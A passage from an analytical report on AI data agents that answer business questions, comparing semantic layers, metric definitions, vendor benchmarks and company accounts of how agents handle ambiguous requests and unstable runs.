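- the reason the metric is useful to investors
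- how management uses it to run the business

A company should also consider whether investors need to know the estimates or assumptions behind the number. If it changes the method, it should consider disclosing, where material, what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. If the change is significant, it should consider recalculating the earlier figures.

The guidance covers published discussions of a company's results, not every answer an agent gives a manager. But under it, published metrics shouldn't differ materially from those management uses internally. A company whose agent counts active customers differently than its annual report does could have trouble meeting that standard.

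Suppose version 3 of the definition counts accounts that were paying on any day of the month, instead of on the last day. The March figure for the six accounts rises from 2 to 3 because account F now counts, although the firm has gained no customer. A manager who compares it with a February figure from version 2 would see growth that may not exist. If the layer keeps both versions, the agent can recalculate February and mention the change. The agent also needs the old version when somebody asks how the firm arrived at a number in last year's report.

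#### Old queries that still give the right number

Queries saved in dashboards and reports don't change when somebody edits a definition. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one rule subtracts a refund from sales in the month the company pays it, and another subtracts it from sales in the month of the original purchase. The two rules give the same January total if the company has paid no refunds, but different totals if it pays a refund in February for a January purchase.

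Zhu and colleagues wrote 32 sets of changes to definitions and checked existing queries against the old and new versions. In 144 cases, the query didn't implement the requested definition, but in 63 of them (44%) it returned the right number on the current data. Comparing the old and new numbers on the day of the change would have missed those 63. Running the queries on up to eight small test databases, built to expose such differences, caught 137 of the 144. The databases and changes were artificial, so the 44% isn't an estimate of how common the problem is in companies.

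Pan and colleagues tested edits to the semantic layer. Before their system accepts an edit, it runs some requests whose results should change and others whose results should stay the same. It handled all 22 edits in the test correctly. When they instead gave the model each correction as a note, it fixed about 90% of the targeted problems but got some previously correct requests wrong.

A definition can also become outdated when the data around it changes. Suppose the software firm launches a mobile app and records its logins in a new table. The entry for `active_customers` still uses only the old `logins` table, so customers who switch to the app are no longer counted. The description still looks correct, and the query still runs. Patel and colleagues point out that such dependencies are often implicit, which makes it hard to know which definitions to review after a change elsewhere. Naming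 an owner for the definition helps only if the people who build the new table know to tell the owner.

### Tests by companies with a stake in the result

#### Eleven insurance questions

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer that generates queries. Two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared it with models that write SQL directly. They ran 11 questions about insurance claims, policies and premiums 20 times each. As dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains, three of the questions need joins that the layer can't express. They therefore had a model add three tables that combine existing ones, and repeated the test.

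| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, original tables | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SQL, with added tables | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, with added tables | 98.2% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer got all eight questions within its scope right and the other three wrong. Ganz and Perigaud stress that when the layer fails, it returns an error message, whereas a model writing SQL tends to return a plausible but wrong number. This is an advantage for a manager who can't check the query.

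The added tables raised Sonnet's score by 25.5 points when it wrote SQL directly, and using the layer added another 8.2. But the model designed those tables to make these 11 questions answerable, and a company can't prepare for its managers' questions so precisely. With only 11 questions, each one can change the score by 9 points. Repeating them 20 times measures consistency but doesn't add variety. Even with the layer, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only about 87% of the covered questions in a smaller trial.

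Bodo, which makes a competing query language called PyDough, responded in September with *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026). The paper reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions and original tables, without hand-written definitions. The system first collects statistics on every column, and a model turns them into short descriptions. For each question, a model writes several candidate queries in PyDough, and software converts them to SQL. If their results differ, another model call picks one.

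Muller-Molina gives dbt's best score as 98.2%, although GPT-5.3 Codex had already reached 100%. The comparison with the 64.5% for direct SQL is also uneven, because Bodo used a different model, a different database and about 11 model calls per question.

Even so, the perfect score suggests that these questions have little to do with disputed definitions. The hard part is finding how the tables connect, which software can often work out from the data. Column statistics can show that one of the software firm's six accounts is a test account, but not whether finance counts it.

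#### One hundred retail questions

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another company that sells a semantic layer. They tested a document of about 9,000 characters, written by an analyst who knew the data. Three models each answered 100 questions about a retailer's sales, once with only the schema and once with both the schema and the document. One question was excluded because it was too demanding for the database.

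| Model | Schema only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 points come from rules stated in the document. One rule is that "sales" without further detail means online sales in this dataset. Another is that the inventory table holds daily snapshots. Without that warning, models often added up the stock of every day and reported totals about a thousand times too high. A third rule sets the current date to the end of 2009, when the data stops, so that "last quarter" doesn't return an empty result.

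This design is better suited than dbt's to studying silent choices, because several of the rules settle choices that would otherwise be open. It also favours the document, because the reference queries follow the same conventions and the analyst had seen the questions in an earlier form. The models had one attempt each and couldn't explore the data, though exploring it might have revealed the snapshots. In a separate trial, which they don't report in detail, Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave similar knowledge to an agent that could use tools, and it did no better than the models with only the schema.

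#### Forty questions at China Unicom

Duan and colleagues, most of whom work for China Unicom, used 40 real questions from the company to compare their own system with one that searches business documents for each question.

| Kind of question | Number | Document search | UniDataAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right metric and scope | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Comparing all regions | 11 | 7 | 11 |
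| Combining several metrics | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 29 (72.5%) | 38 (95.0%) |

The total improved by nine questions, but only two of those were about finding the right metric and scope, the group closest to choices that a question leaves open. Document search often failed on regional comparisons because it left out provinces. UniDataAgent also checks its intermediate results, so the definitions may not account for the whole difference.

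### Context that the agent writes itself

Patel and colleagues tested whether an agent can write its own notes about a company's data. They gave 12 sample questions and the databases from DAB to an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and told it to prepare a text for later use. The agent then answered the remaining DAB questions with that text in its prompt.

| Purpose of the text | Size | Time to write | Effect on accuracy |
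|---|---|---|---|
| Improve accuracy | 2.5 KB | under 3 minutes | 19 points higher |
| Describe the schema | 162 KB | 57 minutes | slightly lower |

The longer text saved the agent from exploring the databases again, but Patel and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on it too heavily. The shorter text may have helped partly because it included benchmark conventions that appear in the sample questions. An agent can similarly learn a company's conventions from old queries, but it can't tell whether anyone approved those conventions.

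#### Strong agents that stop checking

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the database company Oracle, ran a much larger test in *Same Context, Different Agents*, with seven models and 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks. For their layer, GPT-5.5 wrote a description of the data, covering what each source contains, how to read it and how sources connect. Agents received the relevant entries and were told to verify them.

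Without the semantic layer, the agents fell into three groups. "Investigators" examined the data and kept going, "premature answerers" often replied without looking at any data, and "early stoppers" looked but tended to give up.

| Group | Models | Effect of the layer | Effect of splitting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |
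| Premature answerers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +3.0 points | +22.8 points |
| Early stoppers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +4.6 points | +1.8 points |

The semantic layer helped models that tended to stop searching early by showing them that an answer existed and where to look. The strongest models gained nothing on average, and the layer sometimes led them to check less. With the layer, Opus stopped using its tools in 73 runs where it had previously used them, and started using them in only 11. In the runs where models that usually investigated stopped looking, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

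Sourati and colleagues examined 100 cases in which investigators answered correctly without the layer but incorrectly with it. The layer was seldom wrong. It misled the agent in two cases, while in 25 the agent stopped checking. In one task about beach water quality, the layer correctly described a column of bacteria readings, but Opus and Sonnet used only that column. Without the layer, they had found other columns that the question also required.

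These results are compatible with the gains of 17 to 23 points that Rumiantsau and Fokeev found. Their models couldn't look at the data, so the document supplied facts they couldn't learn otherwise. The agents in the larger test could find most of the facts in their layer by exploring. But an agent can't learn which definition of "active customer" finance has approved by finding out how columns connect or reading sample values. Sourati and colleagues' results are therefore a reason for caution about long descriptions of data, but weaker evidence about short, approved definitions of metrics.

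#### Assumptions lost between agents

The last column of the table shows the results when a planner divided each task among specialist agents and another agent checked their work. This setup helped the models that otherwise answered without investigating first, but worsened the results of those that already investigated.

On underspecified questions, the investigators lost 3.6 points more than on other questions, and the premature answerers gained 9.1 points less. Sourati and colleagues attribute the investigators' loss to missing assumptions. On these questions, the investigators stated the assumptions they needed in 23% of runs when they worked alone and in 8% when they split the work.

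The specialists returned condensed results, which could explain how an assumption disappears. One agent might exclude test accounts and pass on only the number 2, so the agent that writes the answer would have no reason to mention the exclusion. The checking agent approved 87% of the investigators' wrong answers. Agents that pass numbers to each other should therefore include the metric, its version and any other assumptions.

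### Choices that a definition leaves open

A semantic layer settles only the choices that its designers foresaw. The entry for `active_customers` defines the metric for single months, so if a manager asks about the first quarter, the agent has to extend the definition. Suppose accounts A and E were active in January and March, and A, E and F in February. The agent could follow the official monthly definition and still answer 2 by taking the last month, 2.3 by averaging the three months, or 3 by counting every account that was active at least once.

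Rankings have the same problem. "Which five regions have the most active customers?" uses an approved metric, but the definition has no rule for a tie at fifth place. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports recurring failures in the time windows and rankings that the agent adds to what the layer generates. Xu and colleagues' models almost never reported how they handled ties. A company can add a rule for each common case, but managers can combine metrics, periods and groups in far more ways than it can write rules for.

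New kinds of customer are harder to notice because the existing formula still returns a number. Suppose the firm starts selling through resellers, who pay for accounts that other companies use. Nobody has decided whether those accounts are customers, and the current filters may or may not count them as paying, depending on how the billing system records them. The layer gives no error, so the answer looks as reliable as any other based on the approved definition.

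When a question goes beyond the layer, Ganz and Perigaud recommend that the agent write its own SQL for exploratory work. That is better than refusing every new question, but the manager needs to know which parts of the answer are official. For the regional ranking over a quarter, the agent could write:

> I list six regions in the top five for active customers in the first quarter because two tie for fifth place. I used version 2 of finance's definition of "active customer". It covers single months, so I counted each account that was active in at least one month of the quarter.

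## Reports from companies that run data agents

How often managers need explanations like this one depends on how many of their questions are ambiguous. The experiments can't measure that, because researchers wrote or selected most of the questions. Companies have the real questions in their logs, but the few published counts are old or come from unusual settings.

### How often real questions are ambiguous

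The most direct count comes from *Know What I don’t Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which collected about 3,000 questions that had failed in a commercial text-to-SQL product. They covered more than 30 tables from fields such as education, finance and government. Nearly 20% of the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable. Ambiguous questions made up 55% of that group, or about 11% of all the failed questions. In most of them, a word could refer to several columns, such as "rating" in a table with three kinds of rating.

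The share of ambiguous questions among all questions could be lower than 11%, because the sample leaves out clear questions that the product answered correctly. It could also be higher, because the sample leaves out ambiguous questions that got a plausible number and no complaint. Wang and colleagues also counted only ambiguity over columns and stored values, so their count leaves out ambiguity about ties, counting units and time windows. The product is much older than the models behind current agents, but this has more effect on which questions failed than on what people asked.

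After talking to users, Wang and colleagues concluded that about 95% of the ambiguous and unanswerable questions were unintentional. Users could correct 90% of these questions once they saw an explanation of the problem.

Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems*, collected a larger set of real questions but didn't count the ambiguous ones. They put a football database online for the 2022 World Cup and logged 5,900 questions in about six weeks. The language model had 148 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Ambiguous questions were one of five problems they noticed, along with unrelated questions, unanswerable questions, languages other than English and misspelt players' names. They published all the questions, so other researchers could count the ambiguous ones.

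The highest figure comes from a questionnaire in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks* (Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig, 2026). It described a company database or a database of publications to 80 students and gave them problems to solve, such as choosing a co-author. Of the 887 questions the students wrote for the database, 434 (49%) were ambiguous, 132 (15%) were impossible to translate into SQL and 321 (36%) were clear.

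Many of the 434 questions would cause a data agent little trouble. The most common problem was missing context, as in "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?", but an agent that knows who is asking may have that context. The second was not specifying which columns to return. "Which publications were released in 2025?" counts as ambiguous because the answer could list titles alone or titles with journals, but a manager would probably accept either. The third, unclear filters, is more like the ambiguity in "active customers". For example, one student asked how many "old and new employees" there were.

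Knowing some SQL made little difference to how often students asked ambiguous questions. Half of their questions were ambiguous before their lectures on databases and 46% afterwards. Dörschner and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that people generally couldn't fix ambiguous questions without help. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that an explanation was usually enough help.

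| Source of the questions | Number | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Failed questions in a commercial product, 2022 or earlier | about 3,000 | about 11% |
| Visitors to a football database, late 2022 | 5,900 | no count |
| Students' answers to a questionnaire | 887 | 49% |

Whether 11% or 49% of users' questions are ambiguous affects how often an agent should ask for clarification. At the clarification rates ABISS found for the largest open models, 38–51% of clarifying questions are needless if one in ten user questions is ambiguous, but only 6–10% if half are. A company therefore needs to count the ambiguous questions in its own logs before it can tell whether its agent asks too much.

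### Fifty questions at an online marketplace

*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed company evaluation. The researchers, who work at Thumbtack, tested an internal agent at what they call a large online marketplace. The agent can look up the schema of the company's data warehouse, run queries and write an answer.

Kolli and colleagues chose ten questions from each of five business areas and ran each question three times with each of two model configurations, called Fast and Reasoning, for a total of 300 runs. They don't name the models. The agent started each run with no memory of the others, and the question order was random.

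| | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | 73% of runs | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% of runs | 73% |
| Average time | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Schema lookups per run | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Stable over three runs | 0 of 50 questions | 1 of 50 |
| Only the values changed | 19 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Tables or interpretation changed | 21 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Fast gave up so often that it failed the check for whether its answers were worth scoring, so Reasoning's results are more informative. Reasoning attempted every question, but on 41 of the 50 it used different tables or interpreted the question differently from one run to the next. A manager who asked the same question twice could get two coherent answers that measure different things. Three runs per question can miss some instability, so Kolli and colleagues treat the 41 as a minimum.

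Two tables may hold the same figures, so switching tables doesn't always change the meaning. Kolli and colleagues don't separate the switches that changed the meaning from those that didn't, or report how far apart the answers were. The 41 is therefore a count of unstable methods, and the number of questions with seriously different answers could be smaller.

#### Close to the right number

Only the ten finance questions had complete reference answers. Each reference specified the tables, period and filters to use and how to break down the result, and took a few hours to write and review. In the 30 finance runs with the stronger configuration, the agent used a table other than the official one 15 times and skipped the expected breakdown 27 times.

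One of these questions was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. The agent picked a plausible revenue table, and its totals came within about 0.3% of the expected ones. Kolli and colleagues still count the answer as incomplete, because the agent didn't use the official table and didn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which would have shown why revenue changed.

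Whether this is a failure depends on what the manager wanted. For a rough comparison, an error of 0.3% hardly matters, and the manager may not have asked for the breakdown. For a published report, using the wrong table is a problem even when the totals are close, because the gap could grow next quarter. Either way, the manager can't tell from the number which table the agent used.

The company had not yet given this agent a semantic layer, so the evaluation didn't test whether official definitions would make the runs agree. Kolli and colleagues measured whether the agent passed finance questions to a person when it should, and the stronger configuration scored 93%. They don't report how often the agent asked a clarifying question or stated which interpretation it had chosen.

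### OpenAI's agent asks, then assumes

OpenAI described its internal data agent in January 2026 in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), which reports that the company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. One employee complained of having many similar tables and spending "tons of time" working out how they differ. Some tables include people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and others don't. The answer to a question about the number of active users can therefore depend on which table is used, as well as on how "active" is defined.

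The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 at the time, draws on expert-written table descriptions, past queries, internal documents and the code that produces each table. The code can show, for example, that a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's own products. The agent also saves users' corrections, either for one person or for the whole company. A saved correction can settle an ambiguity permanently, but personal corrections could give two managers different answers to the same question.

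When a request is unclear, the agent asks a clarifying question. If nobody replies, it continues with a default. For example, if a question about business growth has no date range, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. With each answer, it lists its assumptions and steps and links to the query results.

This combination is more practical than asking alone because a manager who has gone into a meeting still gets an answer. But the manager has to read the assumption. Growth can be negative over seven days and positive over 30, and a manager who skips the explanation may never notice which period the agent used.

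Xu, Suresh and Tang don't give an accuracy figure. OpenAI tests the agent on questions about important metrics, each with a hand-written reference query, and a grader compares both the SQL and the results. This method suits metrics with an official definition but is a poor test of how the agent handles unclear requests, for which the right response might be a question. The post also doesn't report how often the agent asks, how often people reply or how often the default turns out to be wrong.

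### Anthropic's agent and its written guidance

In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (June 2026), Anthropic's data team names ambiguity as one of three main causes of wrong answers, along with outdated information and failure to find the right information. The team's example is the number of active users, which depends on what counts as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look.

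The company addresses this by keeping one official answer for each concept and guiding the agent to it. It maintains a semantic layer and a set of instruction files it calls skills. The main file contains instructions to try the semantic layer first. For questions the layer doesn't cover, it lists about 30 reference documents on the relevant tables, required filters and known pitfalls. On the team's own test questions, Claude never got more than 21% right without these files, but with them it consistently gets over 95% right overall and around 99% in some business areas.

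A published template of the main file includes rules for common choices. "Last week" means the last complete calendar week, and terms with two meanings appear under the heading "MUST CLARIFY". According to the template, the main source of wrong answers is the agent writing its own filter when an official one exists. An example would be guessing which accounts are test accounts and leaving them out.

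#### What the 95% measures

The post opens by reporting that Claude handles 95% of business analytics queries, with 95% accuracy. The accuracy figure appears to come from the team's offline tests, and Anthropic warns that such tests don't measure how the agent performs in use. Claude wrote many of the test questions from existing dashboards and documents about the business. The team also adds cases that users have corrected and improves the files until the agent passes, so the agent may be less accurate on new questions.

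The rise from 21% to 95% is also much larger than the 17 to 23 point gain that Rumiantsau and Fokeev found when they gave models a document about retail data. One likely reason is that Anthropic's files not only define metrics but also help its agent find the right fields among hundreds of plausible ones. The published figures don't show how much of the gain comes from settling ambiguous terms.

The guidance files also go out of date quickly. Accuracy on the tests fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% within a month because the files weren't updated as the data changed. The team then moved the files into the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check now flags changes to the tables that leave the files untouched. About 90% of changes to the data model now include a change to the files.

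#### Old queries and model-written definitions

Anthropic reports two attempts to avoid writing definitions by hand. In the first, the team let the agent search thousands of files with old SQL from dashboards, data pipelines and analysts' notebooks. The agent read them before every answer, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions it got wrong, the right answer was somewhere in the files, but this made the agent no more likely to correct its mistake.

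For example, ten old queries might count active customers in ten different ways. All of them run, and each once answered somebody's question, but the agent still needs to know which one applies now. Anthropic found it more useful to condense old queries into reference documents for each business area.

In the second attempt, a model wrote metric definitions from raw tables and query logs. The definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities the team wanted to remove. The agent did worse with them than with a smaller, human-curated set, though the post gives no figures for this test. Anthropic now lets Claude draft the documentation and makes a person responsible for each definition.

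OpenAI's agent uses past queries, mainly to learn how to write its own and which tables people usually join. Xu, Suresh and Tang don't test what the queries contribute, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Patel and colleagues' agent benefited from notes it had written itself, but those notes drew on the conventions of a single benchmark, whereas a company's old queries may follow several conventions at once.

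#### Errors that nobody reports

In Anthropic's tests, adding a second model call to challenge the agent's assumptions before it answered raised accuracy by 6% but made answers take 72% longer. Each answer ends with a note on where the data came from, how recent it is and who owns it. The note can warn a manager that a figure comes from a raw table. It has no line for how the agent interpreted the question, although the template has a separate instruction for the agent to show its filters and exclusions.

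Anthropic says it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and that people use without objection. The problem may be worse in Slack, where anyone at the company can ask the agent a question. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, point out that people there often see one or two numbers without the charts and related metrics that would help them notice a mistake. In one data channel, the agent answered more than 75% of the questions posted in a month, but Peng and Zhao don't report how many of those answers were right.

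These companies track negative reactions and corrections as a stand-in for accuracy, but this measure misses errors that users don't notice. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and users notice and correct 10. The correction rate is 1%, but the error rate is 5%. If the wrong answers then become more convincing and users correct only 5, the correction rate halves while accuracy stays the same.

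Users may also give little feedback. On the football site, they voted 1,123 times, about once for every five questions, and 949 of the votes were negative. If satisfied users mostly didn't vote, the votes alone would make the system look worse than it was.

### Figures the companies leave out

All three accounts describe what the agent should do when a question is unclear, or what it did wrong, but none reports how often the agent chose an interpretation without telling the user.

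| | Marketplace | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | scores on ten finance questions | no figure | about 95% on its own tests |
| Share of users' questions that are ambiguous | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| How often the agent asks | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| How often it chooses silently | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| How often users correct it | no figure | no figure | tracked, but no figure |
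| Agreement between repeated runs | 1 of 50 questions stable | no figure | no figure |

An accuracy figure can't replace the missing ones because, like a BIRD score, it doesn't show whether the agent mentioned its choice.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models their agents use, so they have a commercial interest in making a good impression. Both still describe failures, and Anthropic's drop to 65% and its failed tests are among the most useful results in either account. Anthropic already logs every question in Slack, along with reactions and corrections, so it could probably count clarifying questions easily.

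### Cortex Analyst, Genie and Fabric

Commercial data agents differ in how they handle ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues compared three of them using the vendors' documentation.

| Product | What it does with an ambiguous question | What triggers this |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | declines to answer and suggests alternatives | a classifier in the product |
| Databricks Genie | asks a clarifying question | instructions from the people who set it up |
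| Microsoft Fabric data agent | depends on the instructions | instructions from the people who set it up |

Snowflake's approach is the most automatic. In a post about the product's design, Snowflake compares the product to a smart analyst who rejects ambiguous or unanswerable questions and suggests others. A reply can contain a list of suggestions, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*. A manager who asks for active customers might see "customers who logged in during March" and "customers who were paying on 31 March", and pick one. Unlike AIR's clarifying questions, these suggestions don't come with the number that each would return.

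This only works if the classifier detects the ambiguity, which the models in ABISS often failed to do. If it doesn't, the manager gets a single answer.

With Genie and Fabric, a company can write an instruction such as "If someone asks for active customers, ask whether they mean logins or payments." The product can then ask about a distinction that matters at that company and that a general classifier would miss. But the people who set it up have to foresee the ambiguity, and although they will probably think of "active" and "revenue", they may well overlook how to handle a tie for fifth place.

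Xu and colleagues write that when the three products do answer, they use one interpretation of the question and state it. They quote a message from Cortex Analyst, "We interpreted your question as...". By default, none of the products returns the other interpretations with the answer.

The products may also lose details when they rewrite a request that the user has clarified, as models did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Cortex Analyst rewrites a follow-up message as a self-contained question, and the Fabric agent rephrases every question. Nobody has published a test of how often the products lose details this way.

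### Why repeated runs disagree at the marketplace

The marketplace results seem to conflict with the experiments, in which a model mostly repeated one interpretation and different models often shared a default.

The size of the warehouse is a plausible explanation. On a small benchmark database, the model receives the whole schema and documentation, so every run starts from the same information. The marketplace agent has to search for tables, and if one run finds a table of bookings and the next finds a table of payments, the runs diverge before the model has written any SQL.

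Companies report that similar tables and columns can make it harder for an agent to find the right data. Anthropic says its agent's most common failure by far is not matching a concept to the one correct table, column and definition, usually because several candidates differ only slightly. Snowflake warns that too many similar-sounding tables and columns can confuse a model, and recommends a separate description of the data for each use, such as marketing or sales. MotherDuck's *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL* compares the BIRD benchmark with one from the company's own production warehouse on column similarity and other measures, and reports significant gaps between the two.

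Searching can't be the whole explanation, though. The Fast configuration looked up the schema less than once per run, but still changed its tables or interpretation on 21 questions. Its runs are hard to compare because it gave up so often, but they are some evidence that an agent can be unstable without much searching.

The number of choices in each question probably matters as well. Suppose a model has a strong default for every choice and follows it 94% of the time. In five answers to a question with one choice, both options appear 1 − 0.94<sup>5</sup> = 27% of the time, close to the highest rate in Xu and colleagues' experiment, 14 of 55 sets. Now suppose a question at the marketplace involves ten such choices, about tables, filters, dates and so on. The chance that three runs agree on all ten is

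$$\left(0.94^3 + 0.06^3\right)^{10} \approx 0.16,$$

so the runs would differ somewhere on 84% of questions. The marketplace figure is 82%. The ten choices are an assumption, and real choices aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the same model could look stable in one test and unstable in the other.

The two studies also measure different things. Xu and colleagues checked whether the answers matched two particular results, so reaching the same number in a different way didn't count as a change. Kolli and colleagues counted a switch to different tables as a change even if the number stayed almost the same. A good way to test the warehouse explanation would be to rerun the marketplace's questions with the same model, first on all its tables and then on only the official ones.

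A company can therefore still learn something from repeating a question when the runs disagree. If three runs use different tables, somebody should find out which table is right before anyone relies on the number.

#### How much human analysts disagree

People also reach different results from the same data. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues had 70 teams test the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. Requiring every analysis to follow identical steps would therefore be too strict for people as well as for agents.

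Brain imaging analysis is only loosely comparable to answering business questions. It involves a long series of technical decisions, and the teams worked independently, whereas a company's analysts can share definitions and ask each other which table to use. A single analyst would also usually remember how they had counted the day before. The marketplace agent started afresh each time, so its three runs are more like the work of three new analysts than that of one experienced analyst.

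Kolli and colleagues don't provide a human baseline for their questions. One expert wrote each finance reference answer and a second analyst reviewed and approved it, but the second might have chosen different tables without seeing the first one's answer. To find out how bad 41 of 50 is, the company would need several analysts to answer the same questions separately, and then count how often their tables and interpretations differ.
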